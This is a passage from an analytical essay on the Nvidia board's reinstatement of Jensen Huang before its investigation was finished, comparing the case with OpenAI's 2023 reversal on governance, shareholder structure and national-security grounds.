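They object mainly to the reasons and the timing. Kahl points out that the chair had ruled Huang out over his conduct, but the board brought him back mainly on grounds of candor and national security. The board did not say that its view of his conduct had changed, or why the conduct no longer mattered. Candor may be part of the answer if the directors had been most troubled by what Huang hadn't told them, but they have not explained that either.

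The directors also reinstated Huang before their own investigation was finished. A separate committee of independent directors is examining reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted him, and Nvidia said the investigation would continue to its conclusion with his full support. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia University, told The New York Times that the directors were choosing to "roll the dice" on its results. There is a reasonable case for bringing Huang back, but a much weaker one for doing so before the investigators reported. Kress was already doing the job, and waiting a few more weeks would have let the directors decide with better evidence.

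### How Nvidia differed from OpenAI

Both boards reversed themselves within two weeks, but they did so under different conditions.

Huang had resigned, so the directors could bring him back without admitting that they had been wrong to dismiss him. His return was also easier to arrange because he had never publicly fought them. He regained his directorship and Jones remained chair, whereas three of OpenAI's directors lost their seats when Altman returned, and Altman did not get his own seat back at that point. Directors often prefer a resignation because it is quieter and avoids a legal dispute. It can also leave the former chief executive on good enough terms to come back.

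Nvidia is a listed company with a single class of shares, with one vote each, and Huang owned only about 3.5 percent, so in theory he was much easier to remove than a founder with special voting shares. But the share price showed investors' reaction to his absence every trading day, and shareholders who disliked it could vote against the directors at the next annual meeting. OpenAI's investors had no such vote and had to work through Microsoft and the staff. Nvidia's employees could also sell vested shares on the stock exchange without waiting for one large sale to close, so they had less reason to think they needed Huang back to get paid.

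Nvidia's stock market listing also affected what the board said. It had to hold an earnings call five days after the resignation, when analysts were bound to ask about Huang. Jones gave them a firmer answer than the board could keep to. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, contrasted the reinstatement with what Jones had said days earlier. Within two days, AsiaOne's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) reported that the board itself was under scrutiny. If the directors were not yet certain, Jones could have said that the search was under way and that the investigation's findings would come first.

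The national security question had no parallel at OpenAI in 2023. It gave officials a legitimate reason to be involved, and the board could hardly ignore their view. Other companies central to the AI industry could easily face the same situation now. Before a removal, their directors would need to know which officials to speak to, and how to ask whether someone is a security risk without also asking whether that person should run the company.

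If their investigators find against Huang, Nvidia's directors will have to consider again whether to dismiss him, even though both the president and investors welcomed his return. Kahl doubts that they realistically could. They would at least need a permanent successor by then, but on the day they reinstated Huang, the only new executive they said they were looking for was a chief compliance officer.
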